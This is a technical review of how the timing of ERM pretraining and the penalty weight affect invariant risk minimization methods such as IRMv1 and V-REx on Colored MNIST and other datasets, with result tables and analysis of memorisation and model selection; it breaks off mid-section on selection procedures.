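Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods on Colored MNIST with and without ERM pretraining. Most add a penalty to the loss, as IRMv1 and V-REx do. They kept the network, the optimiser and most other settings from the original test. They tried each method at five strengths, which for IRMv1 and V-REx were penalty weights from 1,000 to 100,000. Without pretraining, all nine methods failed at all five strengths.

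They then compared six of the methods in more detail. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | What it penalises | Random start | After ERM pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Gradient with respect to the dummy scale factor | 54.0 ± 2.4 | 68.9 ± 1.1 |
| V-REx | Variance of the risks | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 69.3 ± 0.7 |
| Fishr | Differences in gradient variance between environments | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
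| Spectral decoupling | Size of the outputs | 49.8 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 1.1 |
| CLOvE | Poor calibration within environments | 43.9 ± 4.2 | 63.7 ± 2.5 |
| IGA | Differences in gradients between environments | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 50.7 ± 4.2 |

Pretraining with ERM raised the scores of five of the six methods by 15 to 20 points, but IGA did not improve. After pretraining, IRMv1 and V-REx came within about three points of the oracle, a network trained without the colour, which scored 72.1%.

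Zhang and colleagues chose the settings by test accuracy, which makes the figures in both columns optimistic, including the scores slightly above 50% from a random start. The pretrained runs had a further advantage because Zhang and colleagues also chose the best of five pretraining lengths. Even so, selection can hardly explain the 15-point gap between the random-start runs, which failed at every penalty weight, and the pretrained runs, which scored close to the oracle.

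Lack of time is not an obvious explanation either, because the runs from a random start could continue for up to 480 epochs, almost as long as a complete run of the original code. For IRMv1, even the lowest weight was far above 16, where the one-feature barrier appears, so the calculation predicts the failure at all five weights.

An accuracy near 50% is consistent with the outputs having shrunk almost to zero, but a network could score 50% in other ways, so the results do not show what happened inside the networks. To support their explanation, Zhang and colleagues mapped the penalties for a small problem with two binary features and a squared-error loss. IRMv1, V-REx and spectral decoupling all have low penalties near zero output, and random initialisation places the model there. Pretraining moves it away from zero, towards the ERM solution.

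This account best fits spectral decoupling, whose penalty is designed to favour small outputs. It also fits IRMv1, whose penalty rises between zero and the calibrated model. It doesn't fully explain V-REx, because models that rely only on the invariant feature also have zero penalty. However, the maps show that the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one can go uphill or through a narrow ravine, so the second phase may be difficult even after pretraining.

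### What the theory proves for IRMv1

Chen, Huang and colleagues (*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2023) proved results about both stages for a simplified network. Each input has two parts. One contains an invariant feature and a spurious feature, each of which agrees with the label with a certain probability, and the other contains only noise. The network has two layers, and training changes only the first. The proofs track how strongly that layer responds to each feature.

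Their first theorem shows that if the spurious feature is on average more predictive in training than the invariant one, ERM learns both, but more of the spurious one at every step. Colored MNIST meets this condition. The theorem assumes a linear network, enough data, and small initial weights and noise. The result agrees with what Krueger and colleagues saw on grayscale images.

The second theorem covers IRMv1 without pretraining. It applies when the penalty weight is at least:

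$$\lambda\ge\frac{1}{\sigma_0\,|\mathcal{E}|^{3/2}}$$

Here σ₀ is the typical size of the initial weights and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training environments. With two environments and initial weights of about 0.01, the threshold is about 35. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, a wide enough network, very little noise and initial weights below a certain size. Under these conditions, the gradients that make up the penalty shrink almost to zero while the network's response to both features stays negligible.

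The proof shows that the penalty's gradients decay exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ. When λ is large, they almost vanish before the weights have moved far from their initial values. This result comes closest to proving the first half of the two-stage hypothesis, and it does not depend on the one-feature simplification.

However, the theorem's bound on what the network has learned grows with training time, so the theorem describes the network when the penalty first becomes small and does not rule out slow learning later. It also applies only to heavy penalties and does not cover V-REx. Chen, Huang and colleagues summarise it as showing that IRMv1 alone cannot learn new features, which is broader than what the theorem proves.

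Another result shows that if a linear network is pretrained with ERM until it fully converges, at the noise levels of Colored MNIST, the first IRMv1 update strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. Simulations of the same small network agree with both results. Without pretraining, the network learns neither feature. After pretraining, the penalty increases its use of the invariant feature and reduces its use of the spurious one.

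The formulas in the proof simplify for Colored MNIST. After ERM pretraining, the shape logit is ln 3 and the colour logit is 1.73. The shape logit is already beyond the barrier and exactly equal to the value in the shape-only model, so the second phase only has to remove colour. With these values in the update rule, the penalty lowers the colour logit about twice as fast as it raises the shape logit.

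That result covers a single update, and real runs switch long before ERM has converged on every feature. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore add a corollary for a network that has learned colour but almost nothing about shape. They conclude that the next IRMv1 update weakens this network's shape feature further, which would explain why switching early does harm.

The corollary does not specify the size of the colour logit, but whether a large penalty lowers the shape logit seems to depend on it. With a shape logit of zero and a colour logit of 1, the update rule lowers the shape logit once λ exceeds about 8. If the colour logit has reached 1.73, the same rule raises the shape logit at any λ, because the model is then too confident in one environment and not confident enough in the other, and relying more on shape reduces the penalty. The damage from an early switch may therefore depend on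 how completely the network has learned colour by then, as well as how little it has learned about shape.

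## What goes wrong when the jump comes too late

A network trained with ERM for long enough begins to memorise individual images, including those with wrong labels. Once it fits nearly every training example, its risk is close to zero in every environment. The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are then close to zero too, even if the network relies on a spurious feature, so raising λ has little effect.

### How memorisation hides the use of colour

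On Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label in about 5,000 images in the first training environment and 2,500 in the second. To fit all 50,000 images, a network that predicts from colour must therefore memorise about 7,500 exceptions, while one that predicts from shape must memorise about 12,500. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe how networks often learn a simple rule that fits most examples and memorise the rest. Once the training loss reaches zero, it no longer pushes them to learn anything more robust. The memorised exceptions don't help with new images, so the network predicts from colour at test time.

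A simple model shows how quickly the penalties shrink. Suppose the network predicts from colour, apart from the exceptions it has memorised, and is equally confident in every prediction, with that confidence set to minimise the average risk. The variance of the risks then equals the average IRMv1 penalty.

| Exceptions memorised | Training accuracy | Either penalty | Penalty × 91,257 |
|---|---|---|---|
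| 0% | 85% | 0.0075 | 686 |
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.0039 | 360 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.00044 | 40 |
| 99% | 99.85% | 0.000011 | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 99.985% | 0.0000002 | 0.018 |

Test accuracy would be 10% in every row. In the last row, the colour-based model's total loss is about 0.02, which is lower than the shape-only model's 0.56 even at the full penalty weight.

If the margin $m$ (the log-odds the network gives to the correct label) is the same for every example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the dummy scale factor has size $m\,\sigma(-m)$. The square of this gradient, multiplied by the penalty weight of 91,257, is about 102 at $m$ = 5, 0.019 at $m$ = 10 and 0.000002 at $m$ = 15. The V-REx penalty is zero if the margins are equal. If they vary but are all at least 10, the weighted penalty is at most 0.00005.

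At $m$ = 5, gradient descent on the IRMv1 penalty raises the margins further, because $m\,\sigma(-m)$ peaks at a margin of about 1.28 and falls after that. A weighted penalty of 102 therefore makes the network more confident in the labels it has memorised instead of undoing the memorisation.

### Penalties that fall during ordinary training

In an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM alone and recorded the IRM and REx penalties. Given enough training time, both penalties became very small. They conclude that the penalties no longer provide a meaningful training signal once the network has started to overfit, and suggest using overfitting as the cue to raise the penalty weight.

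Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), checked whether such a network still uses colour. They trained three-layer networks of various widths with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 images. They recorded the V-REx penalty and the share of test images whose predicted class changes when the colour is swapped. Both started low and rose as the network learned colour. The share then fell as the network learned shape, but it levelled off at 60–70% while the penalty went to zero. When they repeated this with the IRMv1 penalty, the share stayed at 70–80%. The penalties vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

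### What the proofs cover

Lin and colleagues also prove that any model with zero risk in every training environment solves the original IRM problem. Risk cannot be negative, so a classifier with zero risk is optimal in every environment, as IRM requires. No other model can have a lower total risk, so IRM reduces to ERM.

Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, but near-zero risk is enough. Lin and colleagues show that if no environment's risk exceeds ε, the variance of the risks is at most ε². Yoshida and Slavakis prove a similar result for IRMv1 in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025). If the risks add up to at most δ, then in every training environment:

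$$\left|\nabla_w R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\right|^2\le 2L\delta$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change with the scale factor $w$. They argue that if the training environments are similar and spurious features give a low loss, the penalty can be small during training but large at test time. Over-parameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit the training data, make this worse.

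The bound is loose. If two environments have margins of 10 throughout, it allows a penalty of up to 0.0045, but the actual penalty is 0.0000002. For the colour-only model with no memorisation, the bound is about 1.3 and the actual penalty is 0.0075. The theorem therefore explains little about Colored MNIST until the network has memorised many of the exceptions.

In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove a broader result that does not depend on the choice of penalty. They study linear classifiers with far more input dimensions than examples. Each input contains a core signal, a spurious signal whose strength depends on the environment, and random noise. In some cases, any training method that fits every example with a minimum margin will, with 99% probability, produce a classifier with an error of at least 50% in some environment. In the same cases, a two-stage method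 that does not have to fit every example achieves a low error in all environments. Invariant classifiers that fit all the training data exist, but no method can reliably identify them from the data. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are, or whether the same holds for deep networks.

Nonlinear models can also have a small penalty without memorising labels. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that matches the invariant model on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, but behaves like the ERM solution in test environments that differ even moderately from the training environments.

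### Larger networks and smaller datasets

Lin and colleagues next trained networks with the penalties. On Colored MNIST, they added the penalty at step 200 of 1,500, with a weight of 10,000. The table gives test accuracy at the last step, in per cent and averaged over three runs, for different numbers of training images.

| Method | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
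| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| V-REx | 69.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| ERM without colour | 72.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

With a tenth of the data, the network trained without colour loses 8 points, IRMv1 loses 41 and V-REx loses 37. The difficulty of learning shape from fewer images therefore explains less than half of the decline in IRMv1 and V-REx. Width also matters, since with 10,000 images V-REx falls from 55.2% at 64 hidden units to 32.4% at 1,024.

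Training accuracy suggests that the model memorised the training images. With 10,000 images and no L2 regularisation, IRMv1 reached 95% accuracy in training, about ten points above the most that colour and shape together allow, but only 22% at test. With ten times the usual L2 weight, training accuracy fell to 65% and test accuracy rose to 50%. With a hundred times the usual weight, both were about 50%. At the usual L2 weight, stopping training early raised test accuracy from 36% to 42%.

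These experiments do not isolate the effect of a late jump, because the jump always came at step 200. A network could have memorised images before the jump or during the 1,300 steps after it. Small datasets may also do harm by making a stable feature appear to vary between environments. In a small two-layer model, Wang and colleagues found that the penalties began to suppress the stable feature at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. They attribute this to random differences between the samples.

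Bayesian IRM replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. It estimates one shared distribution from all the environments together and one from each environment. The penalty measures how much better the separate distributions fit their own environments than the shared one does. In practice, the classifier is again a scale factor, with a mean of 1 and a variance that Lin and colleagues tune.

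They attribute the improvement to averaging over classifiers, which makes the penalty less prone to overfitting. The random scale may help because it can keep an example's loss from vanishing. For instance, an example with a margin of 10 has an effective margin of only 2 when the scale factor is 0.2. How often this happens depends on the variance.

### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis try to make the penalty less dependent on the particular training environments. Because their version squares the gradients before averaging them, positive and negative gradients cannot cancel as they can in IRMv1:

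$$J_e(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X^e),Y^e)\right)^2\right]$$

Because $J_e$ is an average over examples, a weighted sum of the $J_e$ is the penalty for a mixture of the environments. Allowing negative weights extrapolates to differences larger than those seen in training. One variant, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the $J_e$ plus a multiple of their variance. The other, mm-IRMv1, uses the worst weighted sum in which the weights add up to 1 and none is below a chosen minimum, $\alpha_{\min}$. For two environments, this is:

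$$(1-2\alpha_{\min})\max(J_1,J_2)+\alpha_{\min}(J_1+J_2)$$

On Colored MNIST, the colour-only model has $J_e$ values of 0.49 and 0.28, while the shape-only model has 0.23 in both environments. With $\alpha_{\min}$ = −1, the mm-IRMv1 penalty is 0.70 for colour and 0.23 for shape, a ratio of 3.1. Averaging the $J_e$ values instead would give a ratio of 1.7, so extrapolation strengthens the preference for shape.

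However, the new penalties are no longer zero for the shape-only model, though they are still zero for a constant output. They are also zero when the model has memorised every training example. When every example has the same margin, all the gradients have the same sign and size, so squaring them before averaging gives the same result as squaring afterwards.

Yoshida and Slavakis first tested a linear model with five invariant and five spurious inputs. mm-IRMv1's error in the invariant weights was 55%, 72% and 29% lower than IRMv1's as the two training environments became more alike. In the last case its error was still 1.01, slightly worse than the error of exactly 1 from setting all those weights to zero. The model has only ten parameters and each environment has 1,000 examples, so this experiment tests the effect of similar environments rather than memorisation.

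They then used ResNet-18, an image network with about 11.7 million parameters, on Colored MNIST. Test accuracy was 64.7% for IRMv1, 66.8% for mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% for v-IRMv1. Over the last 50 epochs, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero but its test accuracy was lower than the new methods', as would be expected if the network had memorised the training data. With a much smaller network, mm-IRMv1 had the highest accuracy, 67.0% compared with 65.7% for IRMv1, but the difference is within the spread of the runs.

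Some of the gain may come from tuning. Yoshida and Slavakis chose the Colored MNIST settings using the test environment, and each new method had an extra setting with ten possible values. Across four image datasets, v-IRMv1 averaged 69.3% and IRMv1 68.2%. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, plain ERM scored 76.7%, higher than any of the invariance methods.

### The route from the ERM solution

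Even if a network has memorised nothing, the loss can rise along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one, as in the two-feature problem that Zhang and colleagues mapped. The label and both features each take the value 1 or −1. The invariant feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training environments, while the spurious feature disagrees with it 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other.

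With squared-error loss, two numbers describe the model. The first, $u$, is its output when both features are 1, and the second, $v$, is its output when the invariant feature is 1 and the spurious feature is −1. Flipping the sign of both features flips the sign of the output. The ERM solution is $u$ = 0.95 and $v$ = 0.38, and the invariant solution is $u$ = $v$ = 0.8.

For IRMv1, the average penalty is 0.00005 at the ERM solution, 0.0010 halfway along the straight line to the invariant solution, and zero at the invariant solution. At λ = 10,000, the penalty term rises from 0.5 to 10 before it falls. The penalty is also zero at $u$ = 0.96 and $v$ = 0.29, very close to the ERM solution. Gradient descent on the penalty leads to this point instead of the invariant solution, and the resulting model relies on the spurious feature slightly more than the ERM solution does.

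This false solution exists because the labels have only 10% noise, as in the example from Kamath and colleagues. With the noise levels of Colored MNIST, only the invariant model and the constant model have zero penalty. The penalty still rises along the straight line, from 0.007 to 0.026, but it falls continuously along a curved route. IRMv1 can therefore work on Colored MNIST after ERM pretraining if the optimiser follows that curve.

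In the original problem, the V-REx penalty falls all the way along the straight line. The difficulty is a narrow ravine where $u$ and $v$ are equal. At λ = 10,000, the loss curves about 200 times more sharply across the ravine than along it, so an optimiser can reach the ravine quickly and then take a long time to reach the invariant solution.

Zhang and colleagues also started networks at the correct solution, found by training without colour, and applied six methods at the largest penalty weight in their search. Test accuracy still fell as training continued. They suggest that the penalties allow spurious solutions or are too weak to keep the network at the correct solution. Memorisation could also contribute, since a network there can still lower its risk by fitting the noisy labels.

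### Large models and single-pass training

These Colored MNIST experiments all reuse the same images many times, often for hundreds of epochs. Large models are often trained on most of their data only about once. Each batch is then new to the model, so memorising earlier batches does not lower the loss or the penalty on the current one, unless the data contain duplicates. Memorisation should therefore matter much less in deciding when to raise the penalty weight, even for a very large model. This is an inference from how the penalties work, and none of these experiments tests it.

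A late jump could still fail in single-pass training. If colour agreed with the label 99.8% of the time in one environment and 99.9% in the other, a colour-only model would have a penalty of 0.000011, as in the fourth row of the first table, without memorising anything. The hills and ravines in the two-feature problem also do not depend on reusing data.

Small batches also make the IRMv1 penalty noisy. For the shape-only model on Colored MNIST, the true penalty is zero, but squaring the gradient from a batch of 256 images gives 0.0009 on average, about an eighth of the colour-only model's penalty.

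Fine-tuning a large model for many epochs on a small labelled dataset is closer to the experiments of Lin and colleagues, where IRMv1 and V-REx did worst when the model had ample capacity and few training examples.

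## How much test accuracy depends on the switch time

Four groups of researchers have trained networks on Colored MNIST with different switch times and compared their accuracy in the test environment. All four found that accuracy depends heavily on the switch time, but they disagreed on the best value.

### Moving the jump in the original code

Krueger and colleagues plotted test accuracy against the epoch at which the penalty weight jumps. Accuracy was highest when the weight jumped after about 100 epochs, well before the 190 epochs they had inherited with their other settings.

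They also cut the learning rate in proportion at the same time. Taken literally, this would effectively stop training. With Adam and λ = 91,257, the learning rate would fall from 0.00049 to about 0.000000005, and 400 more updates could move a parameter by only 0.000002. They probably mean that they divide the loss by λ, as the original code does, which has a much milder effect under Adam.

Replacing the single jump with an exponential schedule significantly lowered accuracy, although it stayed above 50%. This may be because the penalty becomes strong long before the schedule ends. If λ rises exponentially from 1 to 91,257 over 100 epochs, it passes 19, where IRMv1 starts to favour shape, at about epoch 26. This ramp is closer to an early jump than to a jump at epoch 100, so a longer ramp might have done better.

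Krueger and colleagues also ran a random search of 340 combinations of settings on variants of Colored MNIST, with switch times from 50 to 250. The search varied five other settings at the same time, so it does not isolate the effect of the switch time.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, reran the original IRM code with the jump at various times. IRM worked on Colored MNIST only when the jump came between roughly steps 200 and 300. This is hard to reconcile with a best value of about 100, since both groups built on the code from Arjovsky and colleagues. Koyama and Yamaguchi used a different test, but that does not seem to be the reason. They drew ten test environments in which colour disagrees with the label at random rates between 0 and 1, and took the lowest accuracy. The highest of ten such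 rates is 0.91 on average, almost the same as the 0.9 in the standard test.

They repeated the experiment on a harder task, Extended Colored MNIST, and the original code did not work well for any jump time. In this task, 30–40% of the training images also have a blue channel. The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time without blue, but only 25% of the time with it. Shape alone therefore agrees with the label 60% of the time in an environment where 30% of the images have blue, and 55% where 40% do. Only shape and blue together form an invariant feature, which is right 75% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature, whether the digit is red or green, is right 80–90% of the time in training.

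Two differences from the standard task could explain this. First, the network has to learn to reverse the meaning of shape when blue is present. This probably takes longer than learning shape alone, so the network may start to memorise images before it has learned the reversal. Second, the penalty for relying on colour is weaker, because colour's reliability varies less across the five training environments. A colour-only model has an average IRMv1 penalty of about 0.002, compared with 0.0075 on standard Colored MNIST.

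How much the jump in penalty weight matters depends on the network as well as the task. When Koyama and Yamaguchi added batch normalisation, IRM worked relatively well on standard Colored MNIST even without a jump.

### Pretraining length across nine methods

Zhang and colleagues pretrained networks with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs before applying each of their nine methods. For each pretraining length, they kept the best result across five penalty strengths and all the possible stopping points. IRMv1 and V-REx each had 25 possible stopping points, so each accuracy plotted for them is the best of 125 combinations.

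Too much pretraining lowered accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, and the effect of pretraining length was inconsistent across methods.

None of the penalty strengths or stopping points in the large search recovered the test accuracy lost with extra pretraining. Too little training with the penalty is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because the penalised phase could last up to 480 epochs after any amount of pretraining. In the original code, by contrast, a later jump in the penalty weight shortens that phase.

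They call the effect of pretraining length "essentially unpredictable", partly because of the hills and ravines in their maps of the loss. That may be too strong, because they tested lengths 50 epochs apart. If the usable range is only about 100 epochs wide, as Koyama and Yamaguchi found, just two or three of those lengths would fall inside it, and a smooth curve with a narrow peak could look erratic.

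### Pretraining length and penalty weight together

Chen and colleagues measured IRMv1's test accuracy across their grid of pretraining lengths and penalty weights, using the final network from each run instead of picking the best stopping point. Both settings strongly affected accuracy, and they affected it even more on a modified Colored MNIST with the lower label noise from Kamath and colleagues' example.

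The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, at the best settings for each task.

| Method | Standard Colored MNIST | Modified Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| Trained without colour | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

On the modified task, the best of the 30 settings for IRMv1 beat ERM by only 3.5 points, about the same as the spread between runs. A model that uses colour can also have zero IRMv1 penalty on this task, so a good result may depend on where training ends. That would make the schedule matter more.

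The effect of pretraining length should depend on the penalty weight, because memorisation shrinks the penalty and a larger λ can compensate. We can estimate this with a simple model of a network that predicts from colour and has memorised some of the exceptions. For each weight in the grid, the next table shows the share of exceptions the network must memorise before its total loss falls below that of the shape-only model.

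| λ | Share of exceptions memorised |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% (colour always has the lower loss) |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% |

These figures apply to both IRMv1 and V-REx. Going by them, a switch made too late for a penalty weight of 1,000 could still work with a weight of 100,000. The calculation compares only the final losses and assumes that the shape-only model has memorised nothing, so the exact percentages mean little for a real network.

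The penalty weight should affect the earliest usable switch time less than the latest. In the one-feature model of IRMv1, the shape logit has to pass about 0.50 at λ = 100 and 0.52 at λ = 100,000 before the penalty stops holding it back, so raising λ within this range should mainly allow later switches. If so, choosing a switch time at one penalty weight and then tuning the weight separately could miss the best combination.

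### Why a good switch time does not transfer

A switch time that works in one experiment may be outside the range tested in another. For IRM and V-REx on Colored MNIST, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses 400 steps of ERM pretraining in a 600-step run. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tried pretraining for more than 250 epochs.

The learning rate may account for part of the difference. The thesis uses full batches, as the original code does, but lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. If the curve covers the whole run, the first 400 steps are equivalent to about 283 steps at the initial learning rate, which is within the range Koyama and Yamaguchi found. The last 200 steps are equivalent to about 17. The thesis also notes that a lower learning rate after pretraining seems to stabilise these methods, but does not test this separately.

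Krueger and colleagues ran one sweep on a very different task, in which a simulated cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. They added noise to the measurements of the cart and pole, and also included noise-free copies of one or two of these measurements. The copies are a spurious feature for predicting rewards because their scale changes between environments. They tried raising the penalty after 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 iterations, with weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and chose 10,000 iterations and a weight of 1 for both IRM and REx.

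This switch time is far later than any on Colored MNIST, but the learning rate was also much lower. Multiplying the switch time by the learning rate gives a rough limit on how far Adam can move a parameter before the switch. The table assumes that the Colored MNIST runs used the learning rate in the original code.

| Experiment | Favoured switch time | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, Colored MNIST | about 100 | 0.00049 | 0.05 |
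| Koyama and Yamaguchi, Colored MNIST | 200 to 300 | 0.00049 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Krueger and colleagues, cart and pole | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.10 |

The switch times differ by a factor of up to 100, but the products differ by only a factor of three. This suggests that the product is a better starting point than the step number alone, though it could be a coincidence, since the cart-and-pole sweep had only three switch times.

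No single conversion works in every case, because the switch must come after the network has learned the invariant feature and before it has memorised too many images. A lower learning rate delays both the learning and the memorisation. A smaller dataset or a wider network makes the network memorise images sooner but doesn't necessarily make it learn the invariant feature sooner, so the range of usable switch times may shrink or disappear. Batch size also affects how many times the network has processed each image by a given step.

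### Larger networks and real data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks on Colored MNIST. A penalty weight of 1 worked best on the cart-pole task but would have almost no effect on Colored MNIST, so even the rough magnitude of the settings may not carry over to other tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned the pretraining length on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images. The training set has 302,436 images from three hospitals, and the network, DenseNet121, is much deeper than those used for Colored MNIST. They tried pretraining for 0, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 iterations. With batches of 32 images, 10,000 iterations is only slightly more than one pass through the data, so even the latest switch may come too early for memorisation to matter.

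They plotted accuracy against penalty weight for this task, but not against pretraining length. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals, test accuracy over five runs was 68.6 ± 6.8% for IRMv1, 69.1 ± 8.1% for V-REx and 66.6 ± 9.8% for ERM. That much variation would have made a curve against pretraining length hard to interpret, because the accuracies at two lengths would have to differ by roughly 10 points to be distinguishable.

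Other work on real data often uses a fixed switch time. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) introduces its penalty at epoch 500 on all eight datasets, which include house prices, insurance records and yearbook portraits. The runs last 1,000 or 1,500 epochs, and the penalty weights range from 100 to 100,000. The learning rate for the portraits is a hundredth of that for the other datasets, so epoch 500 is unlikely to be the best switch time for all of them.

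Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use delayed penalties, but there seems to be no published curve of accuracy against switch time on a large task. *DISCO* (2025), a study of bias in deep learning, includes a warm-up period in its search for the best IRM settings. *Moment Alignment* (2025) trains classifiers on photographs and text with penalties that start after a set number of updates, and searches over seven values for each of two penalty weights. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) looks for directions inside language models that correspond to concepts. Its IRM and V-REx baselines raise the penalty weight from 1 and restart the optimiser when they do so.

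*ProME* (2026) switches after 100 epochs of ERM on Colored MNIST and after 5 on real-world datasets. The shorter warm-up can still involve far more updates. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of faces, 5 epochs at a batch size of 64 take about 12,700 updates, more than twice the 5,000 updates of invariance training that follow. The final penalty weights on the real-world datasets are only 3 or 10.

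The switch time may matter less when most of the network is frozen. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) applied IRM to text classification, training only a linear classifier on the 768 outputs of a frozen language model, DistilBERT. IRM's test accuracy was 7 to 58 points higher than ERM's across their nine main comparisons. One of the datasets has 80,000 training reviews, far too many for a linear classifier of this size to memorise, so a late switch should do little harm there.

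The penalty weight still affected test accuracy. In a further test, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews as a spurious clue to whether a review was positive. Test accuracy was 73.9% with ERM, 74.5% with IRM at λ = 10 and 70.4% at λ = 100. The higher weight reduced the model's reliance on the names but also made it less accurate on reviews without them.

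## Choosing the switch time from training environments alone

A switch time from one experiment rarely suits another, so anyone who applies IRM or V-REx to new data has to choose it again, usually without labelled examples from the environments where the model will be used. Choosing by validation accuracy, the usual method, tends to lead to switching too late or not at all. Comparing a model's accuracy between training environments works better on an idealised version of Colored MNIST, but this method also has weaknesses.

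### Three selection procedures

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a procedure for it is incomplete. They define three procedures:

1. Training-environment validation holds out part of each training environment, pools the held-out parts and selects the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that test data resemble training data.
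2. Leave-one-environment-out validation trains one model for each training environment, leaving that environment out and then measuring accuracy on it. It selects the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all the environments. It assumes that training and test environments come from the same population of environments.
3. Test-environment validation, or oracle selection, selects the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it 20 queries, one per combination of settings, and only on the final network from each run. They do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method.

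Only the first two procedures can be used when the test environment is unknown. The table shows three ways a run on Colored MNIST can end, again assuming that the network recognises the digits perfectly. All figures are percentage accuracies on images the network has not trained on.

| Outcome | First training environment | Second training environment | Average | Gap | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
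| Switch too early, constant output | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Successful switch, shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Switch too late or never, colour only | 80 | 90 | 85 | 10 | 10 |

### Why validation accuracy favours no switch

Training-environment validation ranks models by the average column, so it selects the colour-only model. A successful jump appears harmful because it lowers validation accuracy from 85% to 75%. The procedure can still reject a jump that came too early, because its 50% accuracy is worse than 75%, but it cannot reject one that came too late. Its errors therefore all favour late switches and small penalty weights.

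A larger validation set does not help, because the procedure already measures training-environment accuracy precisely, and that accuracy is the wrong quantity to maximise. With 10,000 held-out images, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 0.4 points, so a difference of 10 points is far larger than sampling error would produce.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem within single runs. Checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did poorly on the test environment, which the paper attributes to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

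Restricting the search can limit the damage from validating on training environments. Ahuja and colleagues kept the original switch time and used training-environment validation only to choose among four penalty weights. All four are large enough to favour shape on Colored MNIST, so validation could not select a setting close to ERM. This approach works only when earlier experience has already narrowed the range to settings that work, and that experience is missing for a new task.

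### Holding out one of two environments

With two training environments, leaving one out for validation means each model trains on only one. This removes the comparison on which both methods depend, even though the test seems closer to the real problem. The variance of a single risk is zero, so V-REx becomes ERM at every penalty weight and switch time. All the candidates learn the same thing, and the procedure selects among them only on random variation between runs.

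With one environment, IRMv1 still has a penalty, but it is zero for any calibrated model, including one that uses colour. A large weight from the first step could still stop the network from learning, so the procedure could reject a very early switch for IRMv1. It could not detect that a later switch had removed the model's reliance on colour, because training on one environment does not make the penalty discourage that reliance.

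Colour also predicts the label in the held-out environment. A colour-only model trained on the first environment scores 90% on the second, and one trained on the second scores 80% on the first. The average is still 85%, compared with 75% for shape. Each model also trains on half as many images, so it may start to memorise them sooner, and the best switch time for it may be too early for the final model.

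With more environments, the procedure can work if at least one breaks the pattern. Suppose a third training environment has colour agreeing with the label only 20% of the time, and ERM follows whichever feature is more predictive on average. When the third environment is left out, ERM learns colour from the other two and scores 20%. When either of the others is left out, colour is right at most 55% of the time on average across the remaining two, so ERM follows shape and scores 75%. ERM's average is then 57%, while a model that always uses shape scores 75%. The procedure now selects the successful switch, but only because the training data include an environment nearly as unusual as the test environment.

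Recent evidence from ordinary training is not encouraging either. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) selected settings by accuracy on a held-out training environment and found that this missed better settings. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a more cautious use of held-out environments would help. His rule keeps the 16 of 64 combinations of settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy, then selects the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation across left-out environments.

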